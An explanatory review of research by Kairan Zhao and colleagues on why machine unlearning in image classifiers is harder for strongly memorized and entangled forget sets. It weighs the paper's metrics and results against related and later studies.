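# What makes machine unlearning hard: the findings of Kairan Zhao and colleagues on memorized and entangled data

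## What unlearning must achieve and how the study measured difficulty

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model. Retraining the model from scratch without those examples is the sure way to do this, but it takes about as much computation as the original training and must be repeated for each new request. Researchers have therefore devised methods that need less computation because they adjust the existing model. These methods come close to the result of retraining for some sets of examples and fall far short of it for others.

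Kairan Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning gets harder the more strongly a model has memorized the examples it must forget, and the more closely those examples lie among the remaining data in the model's internal representation. Zhao, of the University of Warwick, led the work with George-Octavian Bărbulescu and Peter Triantafillou, also of Warwick, Meghdad Kurmanji of the University of Cambridge and Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind. They presented the paper, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. All their experiments use image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

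### Why a retrained model is the standard

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces early research on unlearning to the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation, and sorts present motives into two groups. People may want to withdraw data that a model should no longer use, such as private records or copyrighted text, or a model's owner may want to correct a model that learned something outdated, biased or dangerous. Liu thinks correction can do without formal guarantees because it is mostly the owner's choice, whereas a law can compel the withdrawal of data.

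The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains all the others. The original model is trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure.

Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so a procedure yields a distribution of possible models. The formal definition that Zhao and colleagues adopt compares the distribution from retraining with the one from the unlearning method. The method counts as an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearner if, for every set $B$ of possible models, the probability of $B$ under either distribution is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus $\delta$. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. The only known way to achieve this for neural networks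 is to retrain the whole model or, if it is built from separate parts, the affected parts. For methods that need less computation, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, so the field relies on measured accuracy and on attacks.

Matching the retrained model is different from getting the forget set wrong. A classifier that never saw a particular photograph of a cat will usually still label it a cat. When Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, removed a random tenth of a standard image collection and retrained, the new model still labelled about 95% of the removed images correctly, so a model that failed on all of them would not resemble the retrained one. Such failures can also harm privacy. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, explain that conspicuously bad performance on an example can reveal that someone had it deleted.

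They also note that the standard does not suit every use. If the forget set carries a harmful bias, the owner wants the model never to reproduce those labels, so the highest possible error on that set is best. They relay two criticisms of the standard as well. Training on two datasets with no example in common can produce almost identical weights, so having the right weights does not prove that a model has unlearned anything. Retraining with other settings can also produce a different model, so a method may score worse for not matching one particular retrained model. Zhao's team reduced the second problem by retraining with exactly the original procedure.

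### The eight methods

Fine-tune, the simplest method, trains the original model a little longer on the retain set alone, in the hope that it will forget the other data. L1-sparse does the same but adds a penalty on the size of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which pushes many of them towards zero. Jia, Liu and colleagues introduced L1-sparse in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) after finding that methods that need less computation than retraining produce results closer to it when most of a network's weights are zero.

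NegGrad trains the model to raise the loss, the measure of error that training normally lowers, on the forget set. This tends to damage the model's performance on all data, so NegGrad+ also lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time. SCRUB, designed by Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to match its outputs on retain examples and differ from them on forget examples. Training alternates between the two sets. Influence unlearning uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then shifts them by that amount.

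Random-label gives each forget example a random wrong label and trains the model on it. SalUn also uses wrong labels but changes only the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive, typically half of them. How much that selection matters is uncertain. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared SalUn's selection with a random one of the same size and with no selection when removing whole classes. The removed class was equally recoverable from the network's internal representation in all three cases. Zhao's forget sets consist of individual images instead of whole classes, so the result may not apply to them, but it is consistent with the team's decision to group SalUn and Random-label together as relabelling methods.

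### The tug-of-war score

A method that pulls accuracy down on the forget set easily drags it down elsewhere too. To capture both effects in one number, Zhao and colleagues defined the tug-of-war score, or ToW:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_{\text{forget}}) \times (1 - \Delta_{\text{retain}}) \times (1 - \Delta_{\text{test}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set or a test set that neither model trained on. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two models' accuracies match on all three sets.

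Take the forget set made of the CIFAR-10 images that the network memorized most strongly, and suppose that nobody does any unlearning. The untouched original model scores 100% on the forget set, where the retrained model scores 23.4%. Both score 100% on the retain set. On test images the original model gets 84.4% right and the retrained model 83.0%. So

$$\text{ToW} \approx (1 - 0.766) \times (1 - 0) \times (1 - 0.014) = 0.234 \times 1 \times 0.986 \approx 0.231$$

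Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the forget set. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalizes overforgetting, which means pushing accuracy on the forget set below the retrained model's. A method that reduced accuracy on this set to zero would get a first factor of 0.766, compared with 0.05 on a set where the retrained model is right 95% of the time.

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right, but a network's outputs can reveal its training data in subtler ways, for instance through higher confidence on images it has seen. A membership inference attack (MIA) uses such differences to guess whether an example was in the training data. Following Jia and colleagues, Zhao's team trained a small classifier to tell retain images from test images by the network's confidence, then applied it to the forget set. The MIA score is the share of forget images that this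 classifier labels as never trained on. The target is again the retrained model's score rather than 1, because a network makes confident predictions on ordinary images whether or not it has seen them.

ToW-MIA is a variant that replaces forget-set accuracy with the MIA score. In the worked case, the attack labels 96.1% of the forget set as unseen for the retrained model and 0.2% for the original, so ToW-MIA drops to about 0.04. The attack is fairly simple, so withstanding it is weaker evidence of privacy than withstanding LiRA, a stronger attack that Kurmanji and colleagues had already adapted to unlearning.

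Both scores are averages, so they can hide differences between individual images. Two models with 80% accuracy may err on entirely different images. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) examined individual images after SCRUB had unlearned forget sets of 200 images from one CIFAR-10 class, averaging over 100 models for each image. SCRUB reduced the risk of detection overall, but for some images the attack's estimated probability of membership stayed far above one half.

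Zhao and colleagues checked ToW by counting the examples on which the unlearned and retrained models give different predictions. They report disagreement of roughly 3–5% for weakly memorized forget sets and 7–15% for strongly memorized ones (single entries in their table reach 18.5%), and take this as support for ToW. The support is weaker than it looks because the count must cover many more images than the forget set, and almost every model is right on the retain images, which lowers the figure. In the worked case, one model is right on every image in the forget set and the other on only 23.4%, so they must disagree on 76.6% of it, but the table gives 7.3%. For the forget set most mixed with the remaining data, the original and retrained models differ on 22.7% of 3,000 images, or 681. That is 1.5% of the 45,000 training images, which matches the table.

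### Data, networks and runs

The team used four pairings of three public image datasets with three standard network designs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains somewhat larger images in 200 classes.

| Images and network | Training images | Experiments | Methods in the entanglement experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45,000 | memorization, entanglement | all eight |
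| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 45,000 | memorization, entanglement | all eight |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 100,000 | entanglement, cheap estimate of memorization | all but SCRUB and Random-label |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100,000 | entanglement, cheap estimate of memorization | all but SCRUB and Random-label |

The team uses "entanglement" to mean how mixed the forget and retain sets are. Every forget set holds 3,000 images, about 7% of the CIFAR training data and 3% of Tiny-ImageNet. The team ran most methods three times and the relabelling methods, which varied more, six times. It reports averages with 95% confidence intervals. Three runs is few, and some of the intervals are wide.

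The team tuned each method's settings, such as the learning rate, to get the best ToW, so the scores show the methods near their best. Nobody could tune this way in practice, because computing ToW requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weaker than usual. They trained for only 30 passes through the data and reached about 84% accuracy on test images, compared with 94% for the retrained ResNet-18 of Jia and colleagues. A network with perfect training accuracy but 84% on new images has probably memorized more than a better network would, which may sharpen the contrasts on CIFAR-10.

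### From random forget sets to chosen ones

Before 2024, tests of unlearning on image classifiers mostly used a forget set containing either all the images of one class or a random sample from all classes. Jia and colleagues treat these as the two main scenarios, and the main comparison in *SalUn* removes a random 10% or 50% of the data. A random sample consists largely of ordinary images, so a method's failures on unusual ones have little effect on its average performance.

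Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, instead searched for the worst-case forget set, using two nested levels. The inner level unlearns a candidate set, and the outer level changes the candidate so that the unlearned model keeps performing as well as possible on it. Repeating these steps produces a set whose influence seems impossible to remove. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the data to forget, a retrained model misclassified 5.3% of a random forget set and 0.0% of the worst-case set.

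That last figure shows how differently the two teams understood difficulty. A set that the retrained model still classifies perfectly is "worst-case" because removing it has no visible effect. Under ToW it would be one of the easiest sets, since the original model already matches the retrained one on it without any unlearning. SCRUB's results in *Challenging Forgets* support this. Averaged over four measures, its distance from the retrained model shrank from 9.9 percentage points on random sets to 0.8 on the worst-case set. The relabelling methods did worse on the worst-case set than on random ones. SalUn's distance grew from 1.9 points to 24.5, mostly because a membership attack classed 96% of the worst-case set as unseen after SalUn, but none of it after retraining.

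The search finds a worst-case set but does not show what its members have in common, so Fan and colleagues had to work that out afterwards. When the task was to tell blond hair from other colours in celebrity portraits, the set contained a large share of blonde women, a common and easily learned combination. Zhao and colleagues, who describe that work as contemporaneous with their own, first picked a property that might affect difficulty, then ranked the training images by a measure of it and took forget sets from different parts of the ranking.

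## Memorized examples are harder to unlearn

Here, a model has memorized an example if it gets the label right only because that example was in its training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defined a score for this kind of memorization, and Zhao and colleagues used it to rank the training images.

### The memorization score

For a training procedure $A$, a training set $D$ and an example $i$ with picture $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

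$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model trained on all the data predicts the label of example $i$, and the second is that chance when example $i$ is left out of training.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "truck". Networks that fit their training data perfectly will all predict "truck" if that data included the photograph. If it didn't, perhaps one in a hundred would, so the score is 0.99. An ordinary cat with the right label might score 0.01, because the network can learn the label from other cats. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

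A correctly labelled image can also score high if it is the only one of its kind. With only one example of a kind, a learner cannot distinguish an outlier from the first of many similar examples, so it does best to memorize both. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

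This is one reason to distinguish memorization from overfitting. Feldman shows that the two are linked on average, because the expected mean memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. For the networks of Zhao's team, that implies a mean score of about 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100. But a mean of 0.16 could come from slight memorization of every image or complete memorization of one in six, and memorization can help or hurt accuracy on new images. When Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, penalized networks for keeping enough detail about each image to predict an arbitrary tag attached to it, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but fell on CIFAR-100.

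For language models, "memorization" often means reciting training text word for word, which differs from what Feldman's subtraction measures. A model may recite a speech that occurs a thousand times in its training data, but deleting one copy would change almost nothing, so that copy would score near zero. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a version of Feldman's subtraction for text, called counterfactual memorization. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use "memorization" to mean how much information a model holds about its whole training set.

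The speech example also shows a weakness of the score for image classifiers. Becker and colleagues point out that two very similar odd images both get low scores even if the network has memorized them. Suppose a network trained on both images always classifies them correctly, a network trained on only one gets the other right 95% of the time, and a network trained on neither gets them right 5% of the time. Each image scores only 0.05, because the network can learn to classify it from the other, but removing both lowers accuracy on the pair by 95 points. The score measures the effect of removing one example, whereas unlearning removes a whole set. A forget set full of such pairs would therefore seem unmemorized even though unlearning it would mean undoing a great deal.

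Zhao's retrained models provide a check on this. If the 3,000 lowest-scoring images had contained many twins, a model retrained without them would have misclassified those twins. It missed about nine of the 3,000 on CIFAR-10 and about four on CIFAR-100. A retrained model should also get roughly half of the images with scores nearest 0.5 right. It gets 52.6% right on CIFAR-100, but 73.6% on CIFAR-10. Removing many images at once can hardly make a model better at classifying them, so the CIFAR-10 scores probably overstate how much these particular networks had memorized.

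### From memorization to difficulty

Zhao and colleagues reason that if a model has barely memorized an example, it would have made much the same prediction without training on it. The original model already resembles the retrained one on such examples, so there is little to undo. If the model has strongly memorized an example, the original gets it right and the retrained model usually gets it wrong. An unlearning method must then change the model's predictions on such examples a lot without harming the rest of its performance. The methods make only part of that change, so the result ends up further from the retrained model.

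That last sentence is an empirical claim about existing methods, because a perfect method would reach a ToW of 1 on every set, no matter how memorized its examples are. Everything before it follows from the definition, as long as removing a set has about the same effect as removing its members one by one.

The definition leaves out the model's confidence, but this made little difference on CIFAR-10. The membership attack labelled 1% of the lowest-scoring images as unseen when applied to the retrained model and none when applied to the original, so leaving the original model unchanged still gave a ToW-MIA of 0.973.

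### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The team unlearned three forget sets on each dataset: the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. These are the ToW results for doing nothing and for five of the eight methods.

| | CIFAR-10 low | CIFAR-10 middle | CIFAR-10 high | CIFAR-100 low | CIFAR-100 middle | CIFAR-100 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
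| Doing nothing | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

The top row nearly restates the definition of memorization. With no unlearning, almost all of the shortfall is the accuracy gap on the forget set, which the memorization score is meant to predict. The evidence about unlearning comes from the other rows. All eight methods score lower with each step up in memorization on CIFAR-100, and all but SalUn and Random-label do on CIFAR-10.

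The methods also improve most over doing nothing on the most memorized images, where their final scores are lowest. On the least memorized CIFAR-10 images, no method beats leaving the model alone, although SCRUB ties. On the most memorized ones, SCRUB raises ToW from 0.231 to 0.780. SCRUB closes 72% of the gap between the original model's ToW and 1 on the middle set and 71% on the high set. The shares are 58% and 69% for Fine-tune, and 83% and 89% for NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100. I therefore take "harder" to mean that the model ends up further from the retrained model, because the methods remove about as large a share of the mismatch as they do on less memorized images, or a larger one, but start from a much bigger mismatch.

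Unlearning methods differ in how much memorized data they leave behind. After SCRUB, the CIFAR-100 network still labelled 40.9% of the most memorized images correctly, compared with 2.6% after retraining. Fine-tune reduced that figure to 12.3%, but test accuracy also fell by almost 12 points. SalUn's lead on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps with SCRUB's (0.780 ± 0.10).

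The methods look worse when the team counts differing predictions. The figures are the percentage of images on which the unlearned and retrained CIFAR-10 networks disagree, and they do not cover SCRUB.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tune | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| L1-sparse | 6.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| NegGrad | 5.4 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 4.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
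| Influence unlearning | 4.0 | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Random-label | 13.5 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On the most memorized set, only Fine-tune does better than no unlearning, and its margin is well within the error. The original and retrained networks both classify every retain image correctly, so the count of disagreements must include images from outside the training data. The top row would be consistent with a count over the 45,000 training and 10,000 test images if the two networks disagree on 17–20% of the test images. Two networks with 84% accuracy could easily differ that much by chance, which would account for nearly all of the 3.6% disagreement on the low-memorization set.

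The count and ToW can rank the same results differently. On the most memorized set, NegGrad+ raises ToW from 0.231 to 0.661 but also raises disagreement from 7.3% to 12.2%. It corrects many predictions on the forget set but gets about 5% of the retain images wrong. The retain set is 14 times larger, so these errors weigh heavily in the count, which treats every image equally. ToW instead gives a percentage point on either set the same weight.

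### Why relabelling looked better on memorized images

SalUn and Random-label teach the network wrong labels for the forget set, which on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy whether or not it needed to fall. After SalUn, the network got 81.3% of the least memorized images right, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. SalUn overforgot these images, making about 560 errors instead of nine. The membership attack labelled 96% of them as unseen, compared with 1% after retraining, and ToW-MIA dropped to 0.054. On the most memorized images, the retrained model gets only 23.4% right, so lowering accuracy brings the network close to the retrained model. SalUn reached 32.3% and Random-label 22.7%.

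SalUn's failure on the low-memorization set may come partly from its settings. The team ran it for at least five passes with a learning rate of at least 0.005, which ruled out the very small update that would have scored best there. The damage may also be temporary. When the team unlearned groups of low, middle and high memorization in turn, as in its proposed remedy, RUM, SalUn lowered accuracy on the first group, but later steps restored it. That fits the idea that a model can learn the labels of unmemorized images from the remaining ones.

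Zhao and colleagues conclude that relabelling methods reverse the usual trend and do better on more memorized examples. They do not restrict this conclusion to CIFAR-10, but their CIFAR-100 results contradict it. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's score falls from 0.964 on the least memorized set to 0.564 on the middle set and 0.538 on the most memorized, and Random-label's score also falls. SalUn left accuracy on the most memorized CIFAR-100 images at 33.6%, far above the retrained model's 2.6%, and lowered accuracy on the retain set by 12 points. Even on CIFAR-10 the reversal is uneven, since both methods score worst on the middle set, and SalUn's count of differing predictions rises with memorization, as it does for most other methods.

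### Later work for and against

Tang and Khanna (2025) say they agree with Zhao's finding in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, where they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with forget sets of about 5% of the data. They mainly study sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Their baseline, which uses ordinary training throughout, is the closest comparison with Zhao's work.

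On ImageNet, all three methods they tested score lower as memorization rises. From the least to the most memorized set, SalUn scores 0.950, 0.718 and 0.450; Random-label scores 0.867, 0.866 and 0.746; and NegGrad (in a form that also trains on the retain set, like Zhao's NegGrad+) scores 0.885, 0.842 and 0.788. On CIFAR-100, only NegGrad's score falls at each step. SalUn and Random-label score highest on the middle set, and L1-sparse and SCRUB score lowest on the least memorized images, where SCRUB scores 0.127.

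Tang and Khanna compute ToW slightly differently from Zhao, using raw differences instead of absolute ones, so overforgetting raises the score instead of lowering it. SCRUB's 0.127 must therefore reflect a collapse in retain or test accuracy. A sharpness-aware variant of SCRUB reached 0.976 on the same images, so the images themselves were not the problem. The CIFAR-100 exceptions look to me more like runs that went wrong than evidence that unmemorized images are hard to unlearn, but they do weaken the replication.

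Khanna has also argued the opposite. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) argue that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier. They analyse updates that start from the trained weights and lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. They count unlearning as successful if these updates move the weights away from that starting point, and do not compare the result with a retrained model.

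Their explanation relies on coherence, which measures how much the loss curves in the same directions for different examples. If forget and retain examples share those directions, the two halves of the update cancel and the weights don't move. If the network has instead fitted noise specific to each example, the directions barely overlap and the weights move away more easily. To connect this with memorization, Chang and Khanna model each example as a shared signal plus random noise and derive upper bounds on coherence for very weak and very strong signals. The bound is higher for strong signals, but by a factor of at most two, so the theorem alone gives the explanation modest support, and much of the case depends on the experiments.

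The first experiment used a two-layer network and 50 artificial examples, half of them to be forgotten. After 90 unlearning steps, the loss on the forget set was highest in the conditions where the network had fitted its training data but failed on new data. The second experiment used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with random noise added to the images to induce memorization and a tenth of the training data as the forget set. After 250 steps, the forget loss was 1.14 at the highest noise level, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 at the two lower levels. After 450 steps, it was 5.58, compared with 2.93 and 2.50. Results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two lower levels, so the evidence for the effect comes from the noisiest condition.

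A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. All three networks ended with a higher loss than that, far worse than a retrained model would normally do on a typical tenth of CIFAR-10. By Zhao's standard, this would probably count as overforgetting. Zhao's team compared more and less memorized images within one network, while Chang and Khanna compared networks trained on data with different amounts of noise.

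The two findings can both be true, and Zhao's tables suggest that they are. NegGrad+ works much like the updates that Chang and Khanna analyse. On CIFAR-10 it lowered forget accuracy by 1.7 points on the least memorized images, 11.9 on the middle set and 51.6 on the most memorized, while retraining lowered it by 0.3, 26.4 and 76.6. Accuracy therefore fell most on the most memorized images but was still furthest from the retrained model's. Zhao's team tuned the settings separately for each set, so this is not a clean test of how quickly each set is forgotten.

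Which sense of "easier" matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. For a deletion request, the relevant measure is the distance from the retrained model. A model owner correcting wrong labels may care more about how quickly the model forgets them, and mislabelled images are often the ones a network has memorized.

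## Forget sets that are mixed with the remaining data

The second property Zhao and colleagues tested is entanglement, or how similarly a network represents the forget and retain examples. They suppose that when the two sets are highly entangled, an attempt to erase the forget examples will partly erase the retain examples too. Every method they tested did worse as their measure of entanglement rose, but their own tables suggest that memorization explains most of that pattern. A later experiment on language models gives stronger support for the idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder.

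### The entanglement score

An image classifier turns a picture into a vector, called the picture's embedding, and its final layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the vector's entries. In a ResNet-18, the embedding has 512 entries. Two pictures with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same class scores, so a change to the final layer's weights that alters one prediction will usually alter the other.

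The entanglement score, or ES, compares the spread within the two sets with the separation between them:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \lVert\phi_j - \mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_S - \mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ in the original model, $R$ is the retain set and $S$ is the forget set. Their mean embeddings are $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all the training data. The numerator is the average squared distance of the retain embeddings from their mean, plus the same quantity for the forget set. The denominator is the average squared distance of the two means from the overall mean. ES is high when both sets are spread out and their means are close together.

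ES measures how far apart the two sets are using only their means, so it can miss obvious differences. If the forget embeddings formed a ring around the retain embeddings, a classifier could easily separate the sets, but their means would coincide and ES would be infinite.

The formula doesn't show how to find a set with a particular score, so the team sorted the training images by the distance of their embeddings from the overall mean. The farthest 3,000 became the low-ES forget set. For the medium and high sets, the team moved inward through the ranking until the scores differed enough. The three sets had ES values of 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100.

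As a check, the team computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two samples that also reflects differences in the shape of their distributions. It should fall as ES rises, and on CIFAR-10 it falls from 0.052 to 0.041 to 0.028. On CIFAR-100 the three values all round to 0.0189 and differ by less than 0.1%, so the check adds little there. The kernel, which sets the scale at which this measure compares embeddings, may not have suited that network.

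### How mixed the sets really were

Two reference points, both calculated from the formula, help to interpret these scores. Suppose that someone picks 3,000 of the 45,000 CIFAR images at random, and let $V$ be the average squared distance of all embeddings from the overall mean. Both sets then have a spread of about $V$, so the numerator is about $2V$. The forget mean misses the overall mean only by sampling error, with an expected squared distance of $0.933V/3000$, where 0.933 is the share of images left in the retain set. The retain mean lies 14 times closer on the opposite side, which adds half a percent. So

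$$\text{ES} \approx \frac{2V}{\frac{1}{2} \times 1.005 \times 0.933V/3000} = \frac{4 \times 3000}{0.933 \times 1.005} \approx 12{,}800$$

Individual random sets would vary around this figure. The "high" CIFAR-10 set, at 1,612, is therefore much better separated from the retain set than a typical random set.

At the other extreme, a forget set of 3,000 images from a single CIFAR-10 class would have an ES of about 2 if the network mapped each class to one point and these points were equally far from the centre. Even the "low" set has a much higher ES, at 310. Its mean lies only about 11% of the typical spread from the overall mean, compared with 5% for the high set and just under 2% for a random one. The three sets differ modestly in what ES measures, but they also differ, by design, in how far their images lie from the centre.

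### Results on four networks

Each cell gives ToW for the low, medium and high sets in turn. Dashes mark methods that the team did not run.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.944, 0.928, 0.759 | 0.836, 0.768, 0.690 | 0.920, 0.626, 0.377 | 0.933, 0.568, 0.331 |
| Fine-tune | 0.952, 0.923, 0.908 | 0.878, 0.852, 0.773 | 0.919, 0.770, 0.765 | 0.936, 0.749, 0.677 |
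| L1-sparse | 0.945, 0.926, 0.836 | 0.867, 0.803, 0.709 | 0.920, 0.884, 0.866 | 0.936, 0.763, 0.737 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941, 0.920, 0.800 | 0.922, 0.844, 0.766 | 0.921, 0.914, 0.854 | 0.934, 0.806, 0.577 |
| SCRUB | 0.944, 0.939, 0.920 | 0.842, 0.831, 0.781 | – | – |
| SalUn | 0.783, 0.656, 0.618 | 0.835, 0.704, 0.678 | 0.920, 0.613, 0.579 | 0.934, 0.554, 0.411 |
| Random-label | 0.767, 0.663, 0.443 | 0.675, 0.629, 0.585 | – | – |

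ToW falls at both steps in all 28 combinations of method and network, including those with NegGrad and influence unlearning, which the table omits. The memorization results were less consistent, since the relabelling methods did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10.

The score in the top row also falls at every step, which is a problem for the collateral damage explanation. That row shows a model nobody has altered, so its score must be falling for another reason.

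### Entanglement or memorization?

That cause is the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 it is 95% for the low set, 94% for the medium set and 77% for the high set. On Tiny-ImageNet it drops from 92% to 38% with ResNet-18 and from 94% to 33% with VGG-16. The original model classifies nearly all of these images correctly, so the gap that unlearning must close grows with ES. The memorization score is meant to predict this kind of gap, and its mean rises with ES, from 0.084 to 0.134 to 0.390 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.159 to 0.222 to 0.317 on CIFAR-100.

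The sorting procedure probably produces this overlap. An embedding near the overall mean gives the classifier little evidence for any one class, so odd images that the network had to memorize would likely have embeddings there.

On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, Fine-tune's ToW drops from 0.919 to 0.765 as ES rises, even though accuracy on the retain set stays at 99.98% for all three forget sets and test accuracy stays within about half a point of the retrained model's. ToW drops because the network is still 61% accurate on the high-ES set after Fine-tune, compared with 38% after retraining. Other methods do lose retain accuracy as ES rises (NegGrad goes from 98.9% to 80.4% on the same network), but they also have more to change on those sets, so the loss could come from bigger updates rather than from the forget examples being closer to the retained ones.

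The team also computed ES for the forget sets in its memorization experiment, so all six sets can be compared. The next table lists them from highest to lowest retrained accuracy, with ToW averaged over the six methods that do not use wrong labels.

| Forget set | CIFAR-10: ES | Retrained accuracy | ToW | CIFAR-100: ES | Retrained accuracy | ToW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low memorization | 21,134 | 99.7% | 0.954 | 30,029 | 99.9% | 0.907 |
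| Low ES | 310 | 95.1% | 0.940 | 964 | 84.2% | 0.845 |
| Medium ES | 1,077 | 94.1% | 0.914 | 2,831 | 78.1% | 0.799 |
| High ES | 1,612 | 77.3% | 0.829 | 3,877 | 69.8% | 0.727 |
| Middle memorization | 32,786 | 73.6% | 0.822 | 58,683 | 52.6% | 0.743 |
| High memorization | 14,737 | 23.4% | 0.589 | 20,529 | 2.6% | 0.572 |

Ranking the CIFAR-10 sets by retrained accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by ToW, and the two CIFAR-100 rankings differ by one swap. Ranking by ES does not reproduce the ToW order. The least memorized CIFAR-10 set is the easiest of the six to unlearn, although its ES is 13 times that of the "high" set. Among the three memorization groups, the most memorized is the hardest to unlearn, although it has the lowest ES.

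The high-ES and middle-memorization sets on CIFAR-10 come closest to a controlled comparison. The retrained model is right on 77% of one and 74% of the other, but their ES differs by a factor of 20. Each of the six methods' scores differs by no more than about 0.03 between the two sets. SalUn and Random-label even do better on the high-ES set.

Zhao and colleagues argue that ES and memorization are distinct factors. They point out that every ES set contains images with memorization scores across the whole range from 0 to 1. All three memorization groups also have high ES, so picking out unusual images does not separate a forget set from the rest in the embedding space. This is a good reason to think that ES and memorization are different quantities, but it does not establish that ES affects difficulty when memorization is held fixed. Showing that would require forget sets with equal memorization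 and different ES, which the team did not build.

All this is a stronger objection to ES than to the idea behind it, because a score based on means can fail to reflect local mixing, where a forget image sits among a few retain images that closely resemble it.

### Why relabelling methods do badly

The team explains mainly by local mixing why SalUn and Random-label have some of the lowest scores on the high-ES sets. If a forget image and a retain image are close neighbours, training the network to give the first a wrong label should spread that label to the second. Accuracy on the retain set would then fall, most of all where entanglement is highest.

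On CIFAR-10, SalUn's retain accuracy instead rises with ES, from 91.4% on the low-ES set to 96.2% on the medium set and 99.97% on the high set (about 14 errors in 42,000 images). Its low ToW on the high set comes from overforgetting, since its accuracy on the forget set is 40.7%, against 77.3% after retraining. Random-label overforgets even more, with a forget-set accuracy of 31.7%. Its retain accuracy also falls as ES rises, from 95.4% to 91.9%, which fits the explanation but accounts for only a small part of its low score.

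The membership attack results are another reason for doubt. ToW-MIA, which uses that attack in place of forget accuracy, rises with ES for both methods on CIFAR-10, from 0.339 to 0.597 for SalUn and from 0.171 to 0.557 for Random-label.

On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, the prediction holds better. SalUn's retain accuracy falls from 99.98% on the low-ES set to 86.8% on the medium-ES set and 82.4% on the high-ES set. On the low-ES set, however, the network still classified every forget image correctly after SalUn, so retain accuracy stayed high because SalUn had changed almost nothing. Tuning for ToW encourages this when the model already scores 0.92 before unlearning. With VGG-16, retain accuracy is lowest on the medium-ES set. On CIFAR-100, SalUn barely changed the network when applied to the high-ES set, and the network still classified that set with 99.2% accuracy.

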